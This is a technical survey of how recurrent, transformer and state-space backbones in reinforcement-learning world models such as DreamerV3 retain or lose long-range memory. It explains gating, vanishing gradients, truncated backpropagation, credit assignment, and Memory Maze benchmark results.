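# Long-range memory in recurrent and transformer world models for reinforcement learning

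## World models, hidden information and the meaning of memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Practice in the real environment is slow and can be costly. A world model is a learned network that predicts future observations and rewards from past observations and actions. The agent can do much of its practice on these predictions instead of in the real environment.

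*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Researchers now apply the term to very different systems, including video generators, and have not agreed on a definition. In reinforcement learning, they usually use it in the narrower sense given above.

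The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019). In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported that the third version, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Dreamer agents store the past in a single recurrent state, and they often lose information from hundreds of steps earlier.

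### What one image leaves out

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, a benchmark in which an agent walks through a maze and sees only what is in front of it. The agent might pass a red object in one room at step 100, then be facing a bare wall several rooms away at step 600, when a reward becomes available for touching that object. The current image doesn't help, so the agent must have remembered the object's position and some idea of how the rooms connect.

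An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not show everything the agent needs. The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a hidden state $s_t$, which changes with the agent's action $a_t$ according to a distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ drawn from $p(o_t \mid s_t)$. A good policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions) must therefore depend on the history of observations and actions.

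Some partially observable tasks require only a short memory. A still image of a moving robot does not show its velocity, but two successive positions are enough to recover it. The red object example, by contrast, requires a memory that spans 500 steps.

### The Dreamer training loop

A Dreamer agent repeats four operations, either in turn or in parallel.

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards in a dataset called the replay buffer. In the first Dreamer, a few episodes of random actions start the buffer off.
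2. Training draws short sequences from the buffer and adjusts the world model to predict them better. The DreamerV3 preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gives the standard batch as 16 sequences of 64 steps.
3. Each state in those sequences becomes the start of an imagined rollout. A network called the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the actor picks again, for 15 steps. One batch yields 16 × 64 = 1,024 rollouts.
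4. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each imagined state. The actor learns to prefer actions that lead to more of it, and the improved actor then goes back to the real environment.

Imagined rollouts take little compute because the model predicts compact internal states and never has to generate images. The actor and critic therefore learn only from those states. If the state at step 600 no longer encodes where the red object is, no rollout from that state can reliably lead the actor back to it.

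### The recurrent state-space model

The internal state comes from a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an earlier agent called PlaNet: the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. It has two parts, a recurrent vector $h_t$ and a random latent $z_t$. In DreamerV3 the equations are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
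\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{image head:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{continuation head:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a small recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old vector each step overwrites. It updates $h$ from the previous state and action. The posterior then describes the present moment using $h_t$ and the actual image, while the prior predicts the same description from $h_t$ alone. The three heads reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues. During imagination there are no images, so the prior's prediction $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$ and the recurrence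 runs on its own output.

Hafner and colleagues found in the PlaNet experiments that the deterministic and random parts of the model were both crucial. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble remembering because it resamples its whole state at each step. In theory it could learn to keep a fact intact by setting some variances to zero, but training may not find that solution.

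The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual summary, that $h$ carries memory and $z$ captures uncertainty. This is correct but omits that $z$ also limits memory. An observation reaches $h$ only through $z$, so $h$ can never store a detail that $z$ leaves out.

Training minimises a weighted sum over the steps of each sequence:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \big(1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]
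$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss trains the three heads. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and sg ("stop gradient") holds its argument fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict what comes next. The representation loss moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the descriptions easier to predict, and its small weight keeps it from removing too much information from them. The floor of 1 nat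 (about 1.44 bits) stops either divergence term from affecting training once the divergence falls below that value.

No term in the loss measures memory directly. The image head can reconstruct the bare wall from $z_t$, which the encoder has just computed from an image of that wall. Memory lowers the loss mainly when the history helps the prior predict $z_t$, for instance when the agent turns back into the red room and $h_t$ already implies what will come into view. Even then, the floor can hide the benefit. A fact that decides between two equally likely colours carries $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nat of information, so if the prior gets everything else right, missing that fact may produce no gradient.

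### Two other backbones, and an overloaded name

A world model's backbone is the part that carries information through time. In the RSSM, this is the recurrent network $f$. Researchers have tried two main replacements for it.

A transformer keeps a representation of each past step. At every new step, it uses an operation called attention to compute how relevant each stored representation is and combines them accordingly. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) notes that attention gives direct access to all previous time steps, so information about the red object does not have to survive 500 successive updates of one vector. In practice, the transformer can attend only to a limited stretch of past steps, called the context window. Long windows require a lot of computation because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

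A structured state-space layer, of which S4 is the best-known example, goes back to a recurrence but makes it linear:

$$x_n = \bar{A}x_{n-1} + \bar{B}u_n, \qquad y_n = \bar{C}x_n + \bar{D}u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the input, $x_n$ the hidden state and $y_n$ the output. Because the recurrence is linear, the layer can process a whole training sequence in parallel, as a transformer does. It can still run one step at a time in imagination. S4 also gives the matrix $A$ a special structure and initial value that help the layer retain information about earlier inputs.

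Both replacements usually require a change to the encoder. In the RSSM, $z_t$ depends on $h_t$, which depends on $z_{t-1}$, so the steps must run in order. Designers remove this dependence by computing $z_t$ from the image alone, as $q(z_t \mid o_t)$. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) made the same change to DreamerV3, tested it on a diverse set of tasks and found that it did not hurt performance.

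The term "state-space" is confusing because the RSSM and S4 both take their names from it. Broadly, a state-space model is any model with a hidden state that evolves over time and generates observations. The RSSM is a whole world model with a nonlinear recurrence and a random latent. S4 is a layer with a linear, deterministic recurrence, and it can replace the gated recurrent unit inside a world model. The abbreviation SSM is even more confusing, because in the PlaNet paper it refers to the purely random model that has trouble remembering, while Samsami and colleagues use it for the S4 family, which they chose for its long memory.

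### Forgetting, drift and credit assignment

If the agent in the maze fails to return to the red object, at least three different faults could be responsible, and a better backbone might not fix all of them.

Forgetting is the loss from the model's internal state of something that it once observed. Drift is the build-up of errors when a model feeds on its own predictions, and it can happen with nothing forgotten. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a short proof that makes the point cleanly. Start an imagined rollout from exactly the right state, and apply the same actions in the model and in the environment. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ bound how much the true dynamics can stretch a small difference between two states. After $k$ steps the error is at most

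$$\epsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i .$$

For 15 steps that gives $15\epsilon$ when $L = 1$, about $32\epsilon$ when $L = 1.1$, and under $8\epsilon$ when $L = 0.9$. These are worst cases for deterministic dynamics, so they are a poor guide to the typical error. Still, $L$ is a property of the environment, not the network. This fits *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022), which found on simulated and real-world data that the system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

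*Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) describes a trade-off between forgetting and drift in models that generate long videos frame by frame. A stronger memory makes a first mistake less likely, but it also preserves the mistakes that do occur and passes them on to later frames. It is uncertain how much of this applies to Dreamer, since drift has far less time to build up over 15 imagined steps than over a long video.

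An incoherent prediction can look the same whether the model's state lost the scene before imagination began or the rollout corrupted it afterward. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) show DreamerV3 predicting an incoherent scene when the agent returns to its original position in Memory Maze, and they describe prediction error that accumulates over time. Either fault could have produced that scene. A probe, a small separate network trained to read a given fact from the model's frozen internal state, can help tell them apart. If the probe can still locate an object just before the rollout starts, forgetting does not explain why the rollout misplaces it.

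Credit assignment is the learning problem of working out which early action led to a late reward. An agent that must pick up a key at step 100 to open a door at step 600 might remember the key perfectly and still never learn that picking it up led to the reward.

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) defined lengths for both memory and credit assignment in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. The memory length of a task is the smallest number of recent steps needed to predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history would allow. Its credit assignment length is roughly the number of future steps before the best action yields more total reward than the alternatives. They also proved that an optimal policy needs no more history than the memory length. This result is somewhat encouraging for world models, because they learn to remember by learning to predict.

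Two mazes help separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the first step which of two goals is correct, walks down a long corridor, and must choose a goal at the end. Every step in the wrong direction brings an immediate penalty, so credit assignment spans only one step, while memory must span the whole episode. An agent without memory can only guess, so its average return is 0.5 out of 1. The Active T-Maze moves the clue one step to the left of the start. The agent must take that step to see the clue, but is rewarded for it only at the end, so both lengths equal the length of the episode.

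Ni and colleagues found that transformer agents solved the passive maze at memory lengths up to 1,500, while agents with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, began to falter at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. These agents had no world model, so the numbers do not apply to Dreamer, but the results suggest that memory and credit assignment are separate abilities.

### What a 15-step horizon limits

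An agent that imagines only 15 steps ahead can remember more than 15 steps back, because each rollout starts from a state $(h_t, z_t)$ that the RSSM computed from real observations. The RSSM updates $h$ at every step of the episode while the agent acts, so $h_{600}$ can in principle depend on what the camera showed at step 100. If $h_{600}$ still encodes the red object and the object is ten steps away, some of the rollouts from step 600 can reach it.

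If it lies forty steps away, the critic has to fill the gap. With imagined states numbered from 1 to $T$, the critic's target $G_t$ mixes what the rollout predicts with the critic's own estimate $v_t$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\,[\,\lambda G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\,]$$

Here $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards, giving them an effective range of $1/(1-\gamma) \approx 333$ steps, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much weight the rollout gets relative to the value estimate. At the last imagined state the target is $v_T$, which stands in for all later rewards. In the first Dreamer's experiments, Hafner and colleagues found that agents with such a value estimate depended much less on the length of the horizon than agents without one. However, the critic cannot recover forgotten information, because it receives the same state as the actor.

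The length of the replayed sequences has more to do with memory. The original Dreamer began every training batch from a blank state, and Pasukonis and colleagues suspected that this limited its long-term memory. They replayed episodes in order and passed the state from one chunk to the next, but stopped gradients at the boundary, a method called truncated backpropagation through time. DreamerV3 instead stores its latent states in the replay buffer and uses them to start each replayed sequence. With either method, information from step 100 can enter a 64-step chunk that begins at step 580, but the gradient from that chunk cannot travel back to step 100 to train the network to retain the red object.

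## How recurrent networks and transformers keep or lose the past

In the Memory Maze example, the RSSM has to carry the red object's position through 500 updates of the vector $h$. The updates may gradually erase the position, or the network may never learn during training to store it. A transformer avoids some of these problems, but attention also has weaknesses as a form of memory.

### Overwriting

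The gated recurrent unit (GRU) inside the RSSM mixes its old vector with a newly computed one at every step. Write $x_t$ for its input, an embedding of the latent $z_{t-1}$ and the action $a_{t-1}$. The standard equations are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{update gate:}\quad & u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)\\
\text{reset gate:}\quad & r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)\\
\text{candidate:}\quad & \tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)\\
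\text{new state:}\quad & h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The reset gate controls how much of the old vector enters the candidate. The update gate controls how much of each element of the old vector the candidate replaces.

If the gate has a constant value $u$ and the candidate contains nothing about the red object, $h$ keeps a fraction $(1-u)^k$ of the original information after $k$ steps.

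| Gate value $u$ | Input to $\sigma$ that produces it | Steps until half is left | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | −1.0 | 2 | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 7 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0007 | −7.3 | 990 | 93% | 50% |

An untrained gate whose input is near zero has $u = 0.5$ and replaces half of the vector at each step. A negative starting bias $b_u$ slows this down, but a bias of −1 still gives a half-life of only about two steps, so the network has to learn to keep information longer during training.

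The table describes an idealised GRU, so its figures are not upper limits for a real one. Each element has its own gate, which changes with the input, so some elements can stay nearly constant while others change with the scene. The candidate also depends on the old vector and can write the same fact back. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU agent that always recalled a cue shown only at the first step of a 128-cell corridor. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3's default model 8,192 recurrent elements, in eight blocks. That should be enough to hold a few object positions, if training teaches the network to keep them.

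### Vanishing gradients

To learn to store the object at step 100, the network needs a training signal from step 600, where the stored position becomes useful. Backpropagation computes this signal by multiplying one derivative for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_{600}}{\partial h_{100}} = \prod_{i=101}^{600}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

The product of these factors becomes exponentially small if they tend to shrink a vector and explodes if they tend to stretch it. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the typical memory of a simple recurrent network without gates at around ten steps.

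Gates let gradients survive over considerably more steps. In the constant-gate example, the direct path through the GRU multiplies the gradient by $1-u$ at each step, the same factor by which the memory itself decays. With $u = 0.01$, 0.7% of the signal gets from step 600 back to step 100, and with $u = 0.27$, effectively none does. This makes long memories hard to start learning, because the gradient that would train the gate to close is negligible unless the gate is already nearly closed. A network may learn long memories in stages, first holding facts for ten steps and then for twenty, but only if the task also rewards these shorter memories.

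Exploding gradients are easier to treat than vanishing ones. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains, gradient clipping scales down any gradient above a set size, with almost no extra computation. Clipping can't restore a signal that has vanished. Numerical problems also persist in practice. When Ni and colleagues trained LSTM agents on an image-based task with a memory length of 1,000, about 30% of the runs produced invalid gradients.

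One remedy is to make the recurrence linear, as S4 does. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that a designer can then initialize the multipliers between 0 and 1, which controls both exploding and vanishing gradients. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) keeps the network nonlinear but trains it differently. A transformer first learns to compress the past into a memory from which a decoder can predict the future. These memories make it possible to train the recurrent network without unrolling it through time, so the gradient no longer has to cross hundreds of steps.

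### Short chunks and blank starting states

Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on sequences of 48 steps, setting its recurrent state to zero at the start of each. When acting, the agent carried this state through a whole episode of 1,000 steps or more. Because no training sequence carried information for more than 48 steps, any longer memory could arise only as a by-product of training.

Truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT) fixes the mismatch between training and acting, because the network then trains on the kind of state it will have when the agent acts.

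Since the gradient still stops at the chunk boundary, longer memory depends on whether what the network learns within a chunk also works over longer spans. The same weights run at every step, so a rule that holds a position for 40 steps may or may not hold it for 500. A gate value of 0.01 preserves 62% of a stored value over one chunk, which may be enough for every prediction that training can reward, but it preserves less than 1% over 500 steps.

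Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a different kind of agent loses when the gradient is cut. Their Recurrent Summary Memory is a transformer that reads up to 32 recent steps directly and condenses everything older into four vectors, which it rewrites after every 32 steps. In a task called CountRecall, the agent sees 104 cards one by one and must state at each step how many cards of a given category have appeared. Accuracy was 98.9% with gradients through every rewrite, 91.4% with gradients cut at each boundary, and 68.0% with no summary carried over. Carrying the summary over therefore gave about three quarters of the accuracy gain even with the gradients cut.

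That figure may be too optimistic for the maze. CountRecall includes a question at every step, which gives plenty of practice with recent cards, while the red object may matter only once in 500 steps. But the test was also harsher than TBTT in one respect, because no later loss trained the operation that writes the summary. In an RSSM, the remaining losses in a chunk still train each update.

DreamerV3's saved starting states can also go out of date, because the buffer holds 5 million steps and an older version of the network may have encoded the same fact differently. Hafner and colleagues counter this by writing newly computed states back into the buffer each time they replay a sequence. A state can still go out of date between replays, and a refreshed state is still computed from the older state that started the sequence.

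### An objective that rarely rewards memory

Even if the gradient reached all the way back, the network would not learn to remember the red object unless the loss at step 600 depended on it. In Memory Maze, a coloured border around the image shows which object the agent should find next, and the agent earns its reward by touching that object. The reward head can therefore predict most rewards from the current image. The prior benefits from memory at only a few steps in an episode, while the image head has to reconstruct a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers, at every step.

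Ni and colleagues proved that an optimal policy needs no more history than perfect prediction does. This gives only limited reassurance about world models, because a model can predict nearly every step well and still fail on the rare steps where an old fact matters.

Dropping image reconstruction is not an obvious solution. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while stopping either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from predicting rewards and values from shaping its internal state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients and much less on the others.

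Pasukonis and colleagues suspected that Dreamer's memory suffers because its world model is trained to remember as much as possible about the environment. They compared it with IMPALA, an agent that learns its policy directly from rewards without a world model, and IMPALA did better in the two larger mazes. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, since IMPALA also trained on longer sequences (100 steps) and used 128 parallel environments instead of eight. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the objective matters. When they added a loss for predicting object locations to Dreamer with TBTT, its average score rose in all four mazes, so the same recurrent network could evidently remember more than it did with its usual objective alone.

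### What attention changes

A transformer layer computes a query $q_t$ from the current step, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each step $i$ in its window of $K$ steps. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

$$
y_t = \sum_{i=t-K+1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,
\qquad
\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=t-K+1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}
$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the encoder captured the red object's position at step 100 and the query at step 600 matches the key from that step, the layer can retrieve the position directly.

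The gradient takes the same short route, scaled by the weight $\alpha$. Before training, attention spreads its weight roughly evenly, so each of 500 steps gets about 0.2%, which is no better than a GRU with $u = 0.01$. But this starting weight falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, whereas the GRU's signal falls exponentially. With $u = 0.1$, the GRU's signal would be about $10^{-23}$ after 500 steps. Training can also raise the attention weight on a single important step towards 1.

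The obvious limit is the window, the number of steps that an agent can process at once. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) calls memory short-term if the event lies within this window and long-term if it lies further back. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so by this definition nearly everything it remembers is long-term. A transformer that can see its entire episode shows only short-term memory, even if the episode lasts 1,500 steps.

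Wang and colleagues tested how limiting a transformer to recent steps affects its performance. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, and can reuse their locations on later attempts. A transformer limited to the last 40 steps per layer opened 24.1 doors in 500 steps, while an agent that carried forward a summary of earlier steps opened 29.1 with about the same amount of stored data. In MazeRunner, a maze task, the two agents did not differ consistently over 500 steps, because recent steps contained most of what the agent needed.

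Attention has no built-in preference for recent steps, whereas a GRU favours them because old information fades. If an object moves, a transformer has both the old and the new location in its window and must learn to tell from the positional encodings which one is current.

A transformer must work out the present state from the stored history at each step because it has no running summary to update. Recalling a fact such as the colour of a cue is a simple lookup, but working out the agent's position after a long series of turns takes more computation.

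### Long memory, but not long credit assignment

In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer agents of Ni and colleagues remembered the clue for far longer than their LSTM agents. The comparison was fairly even, since both networks had a hidden size of 128, the researchers tuned the number of layers for each, and they ran ten random seeds. But the conditions were ideal for attention, because nothing could drop out of the transformer's window, which always covered the whole episode.

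But the maze requires the agent to remember only one bit, and the advantage nearly disappeared in a more complicated version. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and must then choose the matching colour. Transformer agents were slightly more successful than LSTM agents at memory lengths above 120, but both stayed close to the one-in-three success rate of an agent without memory. The transformers did collect many more apples, which requires only short-term skills. The reward for remembering the colour was a small part of the total and became relatively smaller as episodes grew longer, so the transformers had little incentive to learn to retrieve the colour, even though it was within reach of attention.

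Transformers were better than LSTMs at credit assignment only over moderate distances. In the Active T-Maze and in Key-to-Door, where an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, they did better at lengths of around 100, but both architectures struggled at 250. Making the transformers larger helped up to lengths of 100 to 120 but not beyond, and four layers were no better than two.

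These agents learned what to remember from rewards alone. A world model also learns from observations, so it receives a training signal at every step, but this signal helps it remember an old fact only if that fact improves a prediction. A transformer world model should also benefit from direct access to the past if its window includes the relevant step. The credit assignment failure may remain, because a new backbone does not change how the actor and critic learn. Imagined practice gives the critic many more chances to pass value back to earlier states, but Ni and colleagues did not test whether this would solve the active maze.

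### Working out the current state

Lu and colleagues argue that transformers are poorly suited to many partially observable tasks. Their argument starts from regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. They turn each language into a task in which the agent reads a string and then must accept or reject it. An algorithm that can solve every partially observable task must be able to solve these.

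The simplest example is PARITY, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A recurrent network can store one bit and flip it whenever a one arrives. A transformer has to process the whole string with a fixed number of layers. In a softmax transformer, changing one early symbol among $n$ reverses the correct answer but changes the final output by at most a constant multiple of $1/n$. Lu and colleagues conclude that a transformer followed by a smooth policy network cannot solve PARITY at every length. They prove a stronger limit for the hardest regular languages. If numerical precision is restricted and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, any transformer with fixed depth and a width that grows polynomially with string length fails at some length.

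These theorems concern exact solutions at unlimited lengths, so they leave open whether a transformer can do well within a window of a few hundred steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a specially constructed transformer can recognise PARITY if the agent picks the highest-scoring action. They also know of no existing task with discrete states in the hardest class. They place Memory Maze in the middle of their difficulty scale because the agent has to infer its position from its history. Most pure memory tasks are in the easiest class, where transformers excel.

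The experiments compared a GPT-style transformer, an LSTM and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), a relative of S4. On PARITY strings of length 25, the states of the LSTM and LRU formed groups that matched the true hidden state. The transformer's states reflected little except the current symbol until the string ended, when attention processed the whole history at once.

The researchers then tested eight simulated robot tasks that hid either the robot's positions or its velocities. The average normalised scores were 88.2 for the LRU, 74.6 for the LSTM and 39.3 for the transformer. The LRU beat the transformer on all eight tasks, and the LSTM beat it on five. With full observations the three performed about equally, so the hidden information seems to explain the gap. But these results reveal little about long memory. Ni and colleagues estimate that the tasks with hidden velocities need only two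 steps of history, and they also found that transformers learned more slowly on those tasks. In tests of pure long-term memory, the LRU matched the transformer on the Passive T-Maze and beat it on Passive Visual Match, and both did much better than the LSTM.

Lu and colleagues also trained the three networks to predict either the first or the current state of a robot from recorded observations. This test is closer to world-model training because it involves no rewards. The transformer was clearly worse at both predictions, which suggests that its difficulty could affect a world model too. However, predicting a robot's physical state from a partial reading is a much narrower problem than predicting images of a maze.

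### Changing facts and longer episodes

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents replace old information. It introduces the Endless T-Maze, which joins several corridors and gives a new cue in each, making the previous cue obsolete. With ten corridors of random length up to ten steps, an LSTM agent completed every maze, while GTrXL, a transformer agent, completed 1%. A simple recurrent network without gates also did worse than gated ones, which fits the idea that learned overwriting is useful.

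The result is weaker evidence against attention than it appears, because GTrXL succeeded only about half the time even with a single corridor, where there was nothing to replace and the whole episode fitted into its context. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards made its training unstable. On a simple grid task with frequent rewards, GTrXL succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time. When the grid task required agents to track several moving cubes, every agent failed completely.

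*ALER* (2026) distinguishes between retaining a fact, replacing it with an unrelated value, and combining it with new information. PARITY requires combining, because each new symbol can flip the stored bit. Tracking position in a maze also requires it, so an agent might recall a cue perfectly after 1,500 steps and still lose track of where it is.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500-step tasks, then ran them for 4,000 steps without further training. Within 500 steps of MazeRunner, the full-history transformer reached 74% of its goals and the GRU agent reached 64%. In the last 500 of the 4,000 steps in the same maze, the transformer averaged 0.8 goals and the GRU agent averaged 19.1. Clearing the transformer's memory at the start of each attempt did not prevent the decline, so too much old information cannot be the whole explanation. The transformer was also processing sequence positions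 that had not occurred in training.

A transformer world model can avoid positions that were absent from training by keeping its context window at the training length. It then has no direct access to anything older than the window, however important.

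## Memory Maze: measuring what Dreamer forgets

Several features of the RSSM might make it lose the red object. Memory Maze, the benchmark behind that example, measures how much the RSSM forgets in practice. Game scores show how well an agent uses its memory, and probes show what its internal state contains.

### The task

Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated 3D maze containing a few coloured objects. The agent has six actions: stand still, walk forward, turn left or right, or walk forward while turning either way. Touching the object whose colour matches the image border earns one point, and the environment then picks another target at random. Touching any other object has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place until the episode ends.

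The mazes come in four sizes, measured in grid cells. The smallest, 9 × 9, has three objects and episodes of 1,000 steps. The 11 × 11 maze has four objects and 2,000 steps, and the 13 × 13 maze has five objects and 3,000 steps. The largest, 15 × 15, has nine rooms, six objects and episodes of 4,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes at four steps per second.

Because the episode length is fixed, the score depends on how quickly the agent reaches each target. An agent that remembers the maze can take the shortest path, while one without memory has to wander until the right object comes into view. Pasukonis and colleagues tried to remove other sources of difficulty. The agent sometimes starts close to its target, so it collects rewards early in training and soon learns to approach objects it can see. After that, most further improvement has to come from memory.

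Memory Maze also requires an agent to remember more than many earlier tests do. In a T-maze, the agent has to remember one bit. In DMLab, an earlier collection of 3D tasks, an agent can easily tell where it is from the skyline in the background, whereas in Memory Maze it has to work out its position from its own movements.

The pace of the game gives a rough idea of how long an agent must remember each object. The human player described below needed about 59 steps per target in the largest maze. At that pace, each of the six objects becomes the target about once every 350 steps. In the smallest maze, the gap is about 110 steps. An agent may not need to remember an object for that long if it passes it between visits, but both gaps are much longer than the 48-step sequences Dreamer trained on.

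### Scores after 100 million steps

Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV2 and IMPALA, which has no world model, for 100 million steps in each maze and averaged the results over five runs. They trained Dreamer with blank starting states and also with TBTT, which passes the recurrent state from one training chunk to the next. The last row of the table comes from a diagnostic experiment with an extra loss.

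| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (knows the whole maze) | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer with TBTT | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer with TBTT and location loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

The oracle receives the full layout at the start and always follows the shortest path. A real agent has to explore first, which should lower its score by only a few points.

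The human baseline comes from one person, who had experience with first-person games but had never seen Memory Maze. The player practised for several episodes, then recorded ten in each maze size. The standard errors of 1.6 to 4.0 points reflect differences between these episodes, so they don't indicate how other people would do. The player scored slowly at the start of an episode and much faster after learning the maze, which supports the benchmark's design.

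Dreamer with TBTT beat the human in the smallest maze and came close to the oracle. Its score fell as the mazes grew, even though episodes in larger mazes were longer and gave it more time to collect points. In the largest maze it needed about 710 steps per target, compared with 226 for IMPALA, 59 for the human and 46 for the oracle.

TBTT raised Dreamer's average score in every maze, but the evidence for an improvement in the largest one is weak, because the difference is 1.5 points and the standard deviation between the TBTT runs was 1.9. It is also hard to tell how much memory a score of 5.6 reflects, because the comparison includes no agent without memory.

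Too little training could explain some of Dreamer's deficit. To save time, Pasukonis and colleagues updated its networks once every 25 environment steps instead of every four, which somewhat reduced how much it learned from each step. A run still took 14 days, while IMPALA finished in 20 hours. After 400 million steps, IMPALA scored 27.7 in the largest maze, but its progress was levelling off far below the human score. The newer DreamerV3 did not solve the problem either. Burchi and colleagues measured a score of 6.0 for it with TBTT in the largest maze.

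### Why IMPALA might remember more

IMPALA's lead in the larger mazes is surprising because its recurrent network is much smaller than Dreamer's, with an LSTM of 256 units compared with a recurrent state of 2,048. Enlarging the LSTM did not improve IMPALA's scores.

Pasukonis and colleagues conjecture that Dreamer's world model tries to remember too much, which would explain this. IMPALA's network can discard anything that does not help it reach the next target. In Dreamer's recurrent state, wall textures and other irrelevant details may take up space needed for object positions, which may then be lost sooner.

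Some evidence supports the idea that memory adapts to the task. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) tested whether a network could recover an agent's past positions, up to 256 steps back, from the agent's recurrent memory. The agent tended to forget excursions, the parts of its path that looped back on themselves. This fits the claim about IMPALA but doesn't show whether predicting images makes a network forget sooner.

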